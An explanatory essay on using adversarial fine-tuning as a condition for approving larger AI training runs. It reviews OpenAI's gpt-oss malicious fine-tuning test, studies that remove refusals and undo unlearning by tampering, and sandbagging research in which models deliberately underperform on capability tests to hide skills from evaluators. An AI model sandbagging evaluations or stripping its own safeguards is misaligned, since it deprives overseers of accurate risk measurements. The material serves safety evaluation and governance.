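# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a condition for approving more capable AI models

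## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and what would the requirement ask for?

Adversarial fine-tuning is a safety test in which testers train a finished AI model further to make it as dangerous as a determined attacker could, then measure what it can do. The main concerns are biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran such a test in 2025 before it let the public download its gpt-oss model, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

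The requirement would put this test to a new use, deciding when a developer may train a more capable model. Suppose governments halt the training of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models and later let it resume in steps, with more computing power at each step. A developer would get the next step only if its latest model stays below an agreed level of hazardous ability even after testers have fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they can make it.

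### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. During training, an algorithm runs through enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. The resulting weights are effectively a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, points out that anyone who obtains this file is in much the same position as the developer who spent hundreds of millions of dollars to produce it.

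Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity that training uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute used for machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Regulators like this measure because they can set a limit on it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

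Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers do a lot of it themselves, including refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Refusal training changes which questions the model answers but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned earlier, so later fine-tuning can undo the refusal training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that protective techniques can only make this harder. They report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models to disable the safeguards.

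Who can do this depends on who holds the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters and runs the model on its own computers, where it can filter customers' requests, watch for abuse and cut people off. A developer can release closed weights at any time, but the release can't be undone. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the larger version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

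### A gate after a halt

A gate is a decision point at which some authority gives or refuses permission to train with more compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a stepwise version. States agree on an upper limit for the compute used to train an AI. When a "relaxation condition" holds, the limit rises and the agreement enters its next phase. Finke envisions a series of such increases, the last of which could end the restriction altogether. The scheme therefore depends on the condition, which should track the real level of risk even while companies with money at stake work hard to satisfy it. All the signatories should also be able to tell when someone has met it. These two demands conflict, because the conditions that are easiest to verify, such as a calendar date, reveal the least about danger.

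None of the seven types of condition in Finke's survey is a fine-tuning test. They include a fixed time limit, an absence of AI-related incidents, the creation of a single global AI project, and progress in safety research. The closest the survey comes is adversarial prompting, in which testers look for inputs that make a model produce harmful output but do not change its weights. Finke does not recommend any particular technical condition, and would give a new organisation five years to propose some.

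The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a long halt, has published a fuller draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of what they estimate gpt-oss took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft's article on testing lets a technical body evaluate models from approved runs and use the results to revise the limits, but it leaves the choice of tests to that body.

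The draft restricts fine-tuning, which it counts as a training run. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP unless the technical body grants an exception, which the draft anticipates for safety evaluations. An adversarial fine-tuning test that large would therefore need its own exception. Runs below 10²² FLOP, roughly a week's computing on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, need no permission, so a person with downloaded weights could keep modifying them throughout the halt.

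The one partial exception is *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It treats a pause as a stopgap, to be followed by limits that the government adjusts as it measures what models can do. As part of that measurement, the group suggests fine-tuning models to catch sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. But its concern is that models could hide their ability to automate AI research, not that an outside attacker could misuse them.

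None of these three proposals makes adversarial fine-tuning a condition for more compute. Older schemes similarly make AI development depend on meeting safety conditions. *Coordinated Pausing* would have developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only if conditions are met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes bans on development above a threshold until "adequate safety and control mechanisms" exist. The requirement borrows the idea of conditional approval from this literature and the fine-tuning test from OpenAI's practice with gpt-oss.

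### What the gate could test

Before approval, testers could examine the model as built, with its refusal training in place. Most users would meet this version, and developers of open-weight models long reported results on it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper on OpenAI's test, that determined attackers need not use this version. Its scores can also be hard to interpret, because a low score on a hazardous subject may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it declined to answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer.

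Refusal removal resolves that ambiguity by fine-tuning or editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, without teaching it anything new. The modified model's score therefore reflects what the model had already learned. The modified model is close to what developers call a helpful-only model, which answers every request and which they use for their own testing.

Capability training goes beyond this and is meant to raise the model's skill in the hazardous field itself, using specialist data, practice tasks and tools such as a web browser. Wallace and colleagues observe that a model can also gain this skill as a by-product of training for ordinary science or legitimate security work.

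If removing refusals raises the score sharply, the model's apparent safety depended on its refusals. If capability training then raises the score much further, training can give the model dangerous skills it does not yet have. The proposed requirement would evaluate the model after both steps, since an attacker could take both.

### Worst-case capability

The worst-case capability of a model is the greatest hazardous ability that anyone can give it by modifying it within a stated budget. Let C(M) be the score of model M, as built, on a test of one hazardous skill, and let C*(M,B) be the highest score that any modification of M costing at most B can reach. These scores are only proxies for the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot watch whether an amateur builds a biological weapon with a model's help, so they measure things like performance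 on an exam about the relevant science.

Two facts follow directly from the definition:

C*(M,B) ≥ C(M), because leaving the model alone is one of the options and costs nothing.

C*(M,B₂) ≥ C*(M,B₁) whenever B₂ ≥ B₁, because a richer attacker can do everything that a poorer one can.

By the second inequality, "worst case" has no meaning until someone fixes the attacker's budget, B. In practice B combines money, computing power, data, skill and time, so writing it as one number is a simplification. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a compute budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The last restriction is needed because, if B were large enough to build a better model from scratch, C*(M,B) would depend mostly on the attacker's resources and very little on M.

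No test can measure C* directly. Testers try some modifications, score each one, and report the best score, L. B allows every modification they tried, so L ≤ C*(M,B), and the two are equal only if the testers found the best modification B allows. They cannot try every modification, because the possible combinations of data, training methods and tools are endless. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that, with enough effort, evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds.

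An invented example shows why this matters at a gate. Approval requires a worst-case score below 60 out of 100, for an attacker with $1 million. The testers get these results:

| Version of the model | Cost of the modification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As built | $0 | 12 |
| Refusals removed | $5,000 | 41 |
| Refusals removed, capability training on recipe A | $600,000 | 48 |
| Refusals removed, capability training on recipe B | $900,000 | 55 |

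The testers report a score of 55, and the authority grants approval. Six months later, a university group spends $900,000 fine-tuning the same, unchanged model on better-chosen data and reaches 64. If the group's recipe would have cost the same on the day of approval, C*(M, $1 million) was at least 64 that day, and the testers missed it. (If the recipe became affordable only because chips got cheaper, then C* for a fixed sum of money has itself risen, which is a separate problem.) A single score of 64 is enough to show that the model fails the condition, but a score of 55 shows only that these testers did not reach 60 with the recipes they used.

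Something like this has happened with adversarial prompting. Finke describes a trial where testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the system was then offered as an open challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

The inequality L ≤ C*(M,B) is guaranteed only for true scores. Measured scores are partly luck, so the best of many tends to be slightly too high. Testers can correct for this by scoring the winning version again on fresh questions, but they have no comparable way to correct for recipes they never thought of.

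### Releasing a model and training a larger one

The 2025 precedent and the proposed requirement concern different decisions. OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of a finished model, and it tested a near-final version that differed only slightly from the one it would release. At a gate, the authority tests model M to decide whether to approve a larger model, N, which does not exist yet. C*(M,B) is therefore only indirect evidence about N.

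The two decisions can differ. An authority might forbid the release of M because fine-tuning makes it dangerous, but still allow a developer that keeps its weights closed and well guarded to train N. Or it might find M harmless enough to publish but refuse the larger run because M is just below the capability threshold (the level of ability above which approval fails) and N would probably cross it. *Certified Safe* separates approval before training from approval before deployment for a related reason, which is that thieves can steal a model that has been trained but never deployed, and a rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent the theft.

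It is uncertain how far a score for M supports a conclusion about N. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot provide reliable forecasts of future models' capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance. Developers usually allow for this uncertainty by setting a warning threshold below the real one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes such buffers in terms of months or "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. A gate that relied on C*(M,B) would need a buffer large enough to cover both the modifications that the testers missed and the increase in capability from M to N.

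Finke urges AI companies to turn their existing conditions for releasing a model, which are necessary conditions, into sufficient conditions that could be used for raising a compute limit. This is a demanding change for adversarial fine-tuning. A lower bound works well when the test is a necessary condition, because a high score is enough reason to stop. For the test to be a sufficient condition, a low score must be enough reason to go ahead, and a lower bound on M cannot justify that for M, let alone for N.

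## Why test a modified model instead of the one that will be used?

It makes sense to modify a model before testing it because the unmodified model can score far below what it is able to do. The model may refuse to answer, the testers may not find the prompt that gets a good answer, or the model may underperform on purpose. There is good evidence for the first two problems, but the evidence for the third comes almost entirely from models that researchers built to misbehave.

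### Refusals hide ability

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much refusals conceal by scoring models with their safeguards intact and again after removing them. The difference between the two scores is the safety gap. The tests covered five sizes of Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. One removal method was fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful requests with compliant answers. The other was refusal ablation, which edits the weights without training to suppress the internal signal that accompanies a refusal.

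Ideally the score would come from dangerous questions with expert answers, but the team knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiplied two substitutes instead:

E = a × c

Here a is accuracy on WMDP, a set of mostly harmless multiple-choice questions that test background knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The compliance rate, c, is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Their product, E, stands for "effective dangerous capabilities".

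On biology, the accuracy of the Llama models rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. Because accuracy (a) stays nearly constant, the gap is roughly a times the rise in compliance (c). A 90-point rise in compliance would add about 0.50 to E for a model with 55% accuracy and about 0.77 for one with 85%, so the gap widens as models grow.

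This matters for an approval gate, where an authority compares one model with the next. E stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, regardless of size. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied more often even as released. An authority that tested only the original models would have seen little change across a 400-fold increase in size, even though the knowledge the models were refusing to share kept growing.

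The trend is more informative than the absolute values. A model that knew nothing, guessed among four options and answered every request would still get an E of 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that E is too high if models handle dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. They studied only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards. The method used to remove the safeguards also matters. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original on harmless trivia, while refusal ablation did no visible damage. Careless fine-tuning can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. *TamperBench* (2026), a later framework for such tests, measures general capability alongside harmfulness, which would reveal such damage.

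For a multiple-choice exam, testers may not need to remove refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused. This method fails when the model has to write a plan or use tools over many steps, because a refusal leaves nothing to score.

### Prompts miss what fine-tuning finds

Testers could also leave the weights unchanged and look for prompts that get past the safeguards. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with changing the model itself.

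All their models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sixty-five had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help with weapons. The team applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight snapshots from each, and added one model that other researchers had released. Nine more were existing variants, eight of which had been tuned to refuse harmful requests.

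The team ran eleven attacks on the unlearned models. Five used prompts, some found by automated search and one written by hand. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two disturbed its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it. One of the fine-tuning attacks used only ordinary encyclopaedia text.

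The following accuracies are on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing gives 25%. They cover the original model and the best snapshot from four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
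| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Testers who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, since the model still scored close to chance. Tampering with the model restored nearly all of the suppressed capability. Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that resisted tampering, but it produced models that struggled to write fluently, so its resistance had little practical value.

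Che and colleagues then examined whether tampering can help predict how well unknown prompt attacks would work, using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. For a harder test, the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A fine-tuning score was thus usually a safe overestimate of what prompts could achieve, but an authority could not treat it as a guaranteed limit, because it was too low for the other five models, or about 8%.

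The milder forms of tampering also helped predict how vulnerable models were to prompt attacks. Disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all worked best on roughly the same models that were most vulnerable to prompts. For the institute's private attack, this pattern was clear only for deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model for predicting worst-case prompt attacks modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual success, from 0.77 to 0.83.

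The results carried over poorly from one test to another. Tampering success on WMDP was only weakly informative about results on a different biology evaluation, written by the institute, once the team had allowed for the general correlation between the two tests. Testers therefore have to measure the hazard they care about rather than infer it from a related one. Among the nine existing variants, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, though nine models were too few to establish a correlation. All the models in the study also derive from a single small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

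### A model may sandbag

In both studies, the models had no reason to underperform on the test itself. That may not hold when the test decides whether a model is approved, because the developer gains from a low score and a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test. *AI Sandbagging* showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones.

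To test whether training exposes hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

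Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. A multiple-choice knowledge test took a few hundred. Training on one locked subject generally unlocked the others, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock them.

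When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model's performance stalled below its true level however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any, recovered most of the coding skill but did worse on maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Both methods could run into trouble in an approval test. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the available experts, nobody can write good enough demonstrations, and for many steps in building a weapon nobody can safely check the answers.

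*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial version of the exercise. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a weaker model on some or all of the tests. A blue team had to identify those two. It spent 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It judged one of the five correctly, and the only model it declared fit to deploy was one of the two that were sandbagging.

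The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of one sandbagging model. The team ran out of time to try this on the other, but the researchers later found that it worked there too. Even with the extra time and access, the team got only two out of five correct.

Training the models not to refuse did not improve either sandbagging model's performance. A model can answer every question and still answer badly on purpose, so removing refusals is not enough to rule out sandbagging. Developers like to test a model trained this way, known as a helpful-only model, because they can use the same one for many capabilities, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains. Training on other tasks exposed the model that underperformed on everything, but not the one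 that underperformed only on hacking challenges. Testers should therefore train on the hazardous task itself.

There were also false alarms. One honest model gained 10 points on a difficult science exam after a single demonstration, and the blue team continued to believe it was a sandbagger. This error would be serious if the authority meant to punish sandbagging. It matters much less for a condition based on worst-case capability, because an attacker could obtain the same 10 points whether or not the model had been sandbagging.

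More recent work has tried to recover hidden ability without training. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted a model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. Across eleven password-locked models, they recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning does, using only two to five pairs of examples. An adjustment derived from school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge. However, the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had produced the sandbagging, which an outside tester may not know. A tester who can use such methods can also fine-tune the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes two other internal adjustments and acknowledges that both need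 access to the weights, which is already enough to recover hidden ability by fine-tuning.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such a model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Researchers are now building harder cases. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model trained so that both its answers and its internal representations change when the password is missing.

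### Does fine-tuning reveal the danger or create it?

A developer whose model fails the test can object that the testers created the danger themselves by training the model on hacking until it could hack, and that almost any model would fail after enough of this training.

A skill that testers create within the attacker's budget counts towards the model's worst-case capability, because an attacker could create it too. It still matters whether the skill was latent or newly taught. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, whereas teaching a new one requires more information. The distinction also affects what the authority can conclude about the next, larger model. Latent ability in the current model came from its ordinary training, so a larger run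 of the same kind will probably produce more of it. If the skill came from the testers' own data, the result may reveal more about that data than about either model.

Testers cannot tell from the final score whether fine-tuning brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. In both cases, the model can perform the same before fine-tuning and improve with more data, so testers have to look at how the score rose.

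Two results suggest that the attacks restored old knowledge rather than teaching the model something new. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, a single training step on non-hazardous biology text raised the hazardous-knowledge score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught the model that much about dangerous biology. The original model also scored 70% before unlearning, and the attacks brought accuracy back to about that level and no higher, as one would expect if they were only recovering what the model already knew.

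The model needed little new information, which is another clue that it already had the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap under study. So few parameters cannot hold much new knowledge. *Bits That Count* reports that when a skill is latent, a few bits of information in a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

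Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement, the excess description length (EDL). Let ℓᵢ be the model's surprise at the correct answer to training example i, measured in bits just before it trains on that example. Let L be its average surprise on new questions once training is over. Then, adding up over all the examples,

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Excess description length (EDL) is the amount of information that a model absorbed from the training examples and can use on new questions. In a hypothetical case, two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each goes from 2 bits of surprise per question to 0.5. The first model's surprise drops to 1.1 bits after one example, 0.6 after two, and 0.5 after three. Adding up the excess over 0.5 gives an EDL of 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.2 bits. The second model's surprise falls evenly over the whole run, so the excess averages about 0.75 bits per example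 and the EDL is about 750 bits. Scores taken before and after training would be the same for both models, but the difference in EDL indicates that the first probably had the skill already and the second had to learn it.

Real curves are harder to read. A model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the expected answer format, which can look like a latent skill being released. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Slow recovery can also mislead, by making an existing skill look newly learned. The password-locked models had the multiple-choice knowledge all along but still needed hundreds of examples to recover it. EDL also depends on the training method, and it averages over all the test questions. A skill that matters for 1% of them therefore contributes about a hundredth as much as one that matters for all of them, even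 if that 1% contains the dangerous step.

Control models help with some of this. Testers can give a weaker model, or one they know to be honest, the same training and see how much it improves. Taylor and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, which gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks, so a gain of that size in another model proves little. Training on random answers is a useful control for EDL, which should then be near zero because there is nothing to learn. Reference-grafting provides a different check because it adjusts the activations without changing the weights. If it yields the same score as fine-tuning, the skill was probably already in the weights.

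Even a good control leaves some doubt. For the model that sandbagged on hacking challenges, the password raised its score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Most of the improvement from training went beyond the ability that the password unlocked, even though the researchers had built the model and knew exactly how they had locked it. Testers checking a model before approval would have no password for comparison. They could still publish the score after each increase in training data, beside the same curve for a control model, so that the authority could see how much of the rise came early and how much also occurred in the control.

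## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss before release, and what did it find?

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in two fields, biology and hacking. It found that neither version performed better overall than o3, a model it already offered to customers and had judged to be below its danger threshold. The biology version scored substantially higher than the original on many tests, while the hacking version barely improved. OpenAI published these results with gpt-oss's weights on 5 August 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, an article from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing.

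Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach what OpenAI calls High capability, and whether releasing it would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion parameters.

### The danger threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines "High capability." In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. The policy also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss specifically for self-improvement because it was not close to High capability in that area and they doubted that a small amount of fine-tuning would change that.

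Test scores don't directly measure how much a model would help a novice, so the team relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss is less capable than o3, it should be below High as well. This reasoning depends on the tests covering the skills that matter and on OpenAI being right about o3. There was little room for error in biology. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and that reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. OpenAI was also already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

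For the biology comparison, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, which approximates what an attacker could get from a closed-weight model by tricking it into answering. For the hacking comparison, it used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

### The assumed attacker

The study assumes an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing time, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption rests only partly on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, puts the larger model's training run at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, so an attacker at the upper end of the budget could have paid for the computing time in the original run. They would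 still lack the expertise, the training data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run. For a much larger model, the same budget would cover only a small fraction of the original training cost.

The testers used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods for reinforcement learning, so an outsider with the same money would probably have achieved less in 2025. But the seven-figure budget describes the attacker they were imitating and does not show how much OpenAI spent on the test. When outside reviewers asked about the attacker's resources, OpenAI clarified its assumptions and left cost estimates for later. It is therefore unclear whether the testers came close to doing all that the budget allows.

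### Removing the refusals

As released, gpt-oss was fairly resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When OpenAI put forbidden requests inside known jailbreaks, the larger model avoided unsafe answers about 98% to 99% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues removed that protection by fine-tuning the model with additional reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. They found that this training could leave the model's general abilities intact, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

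Outsiders have also removed the model's refusals, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. An approval test that relied on those refusals would have been out of date almost immediately.

### Biology

For the biology version, the testers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be more capable in biology. They trained it to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models. They also trained it on specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early trials, it was furthest below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments), so they added exercises in that skill. To prevent cheating, they blocked websites that might contain answers to the tests.

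The team then ran four internal tests. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. An 80th-percentile score means that about a fifth of the experts scored higher.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
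| Long-form biorisk questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% (the experts' most common answers); 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix an error in a published protocol | 54% (80th percentile); 42% (median) | Below both | Slightly above DeepSeek |
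| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Clearly above |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss answered written questions well but was much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. It remained below expert level even after training aimed at that weakness. A novice would probably need help with failed experiments often, so these low scores are the study's best evidence that the model was below the High threshold.

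TroubleshootingBench makes that evidence more reliable. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which a model may have seen in training or find online. For the new test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, changed several steps if a procedure came from a publication, and invented realistic errors. Twelve scientists with doctorates answered one question on each of the 52 protocols, and every model scored below the 80th percentile of that group.

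The comparison with o3 was closer. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model was one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge and behind it on the other three tests. In the model card, OpenAI puts o3 first on tacit knowledge as well. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the release version, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks from new technology, supplied four more tests, covering work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and very rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. This weakens the argument from o3, because it leaves no margin between the fine-tuned model and o3. However, in a broader assessment that included manual probing, SecureBio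 found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes running three of these outside tests on a newer OpenAI model, including a helpful-only version of it. Refusals have become a bigger problem since 2025, when only one of OpenAI's four internal tests drew many refusals. In a later round of testing, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in its pathogen and molecular biology tests, but outscored the model under test on the questions they answered.

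Wallace and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this extra computation did not improve the scores.

OpenAI examined whether an attacker might gain from training gpt-oss on more biology text. Before training the model, OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, after removing refusals from both. Their biology scores were similar, so OpenAI infers that an attacker might not gain much quickly from such training. But the comparison concerned the halved collections, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if someone restored the hazardous documents.

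OpenAI's finding that releasing gpt-oss would not add much to existing open-weight models depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, too late for SecureBio's analysis, but OpenAI added them to its own comparison. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model then came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Without these two models, gpt-oss would have stood out more, even though its abilities would have been the same.

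### Hacking

For the hacking version, the testers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges of high-school, college or unclassified difficulty and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a command line with standard security tools, and a web browser that could not open pages containing solutions.

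Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored 3 percentage points below o3. These scores count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so they already account for some persistence.

The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues indicate that hints led to some successes, but according to the model card, no model solved any of the five even with hints. The team had no human scores for comparison but expected a security professional to solve all five.

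A score of zero is good evidence that a model cannot yet carry out such an attack alone, but fine-tuning may still have brought it closer. A model that went from completing one step in ten to completing nine would still score zero, and the next, slightly better model might pass. An authority that used cyber ranges to decide whether to allow a larger training run would get earlier warning if it also scored the individual steps.

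The team tried several other ways to raise the hacking score. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and they had it generate several possible next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

They also estimated what sheer persistence could achieve, by fitting a curve to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. α is 1 if they are fully independent and lower if the model tends to repeat the same mistakes, which makes extra attempts less helpful.

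If p were 0.15, for example, the model would solve 86% of challenges within 12 attempts with α = 1, but only 33% with α = 0.36. At the lower α, it would need about 385 attempts to reach 75%. The team estimated that the real model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

Whether 367 attempts is a serious obstacle depends on the target. An attacker can search downloaded code for weaknesses as often as the budget allows, and nobody will notice. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts are likely to attract attention. The figure is also only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates well beyond the number of attempts the team ran.

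### Why biology improved and hacking did not

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. Neither helped with hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, and the model did not try browsing in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%.

The hacking practice itself added very little. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, ignoring hints or giving up too early on approaches that were working, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, so the team was not surprised that a few hundred hacking puzzles did not make it much better at them.

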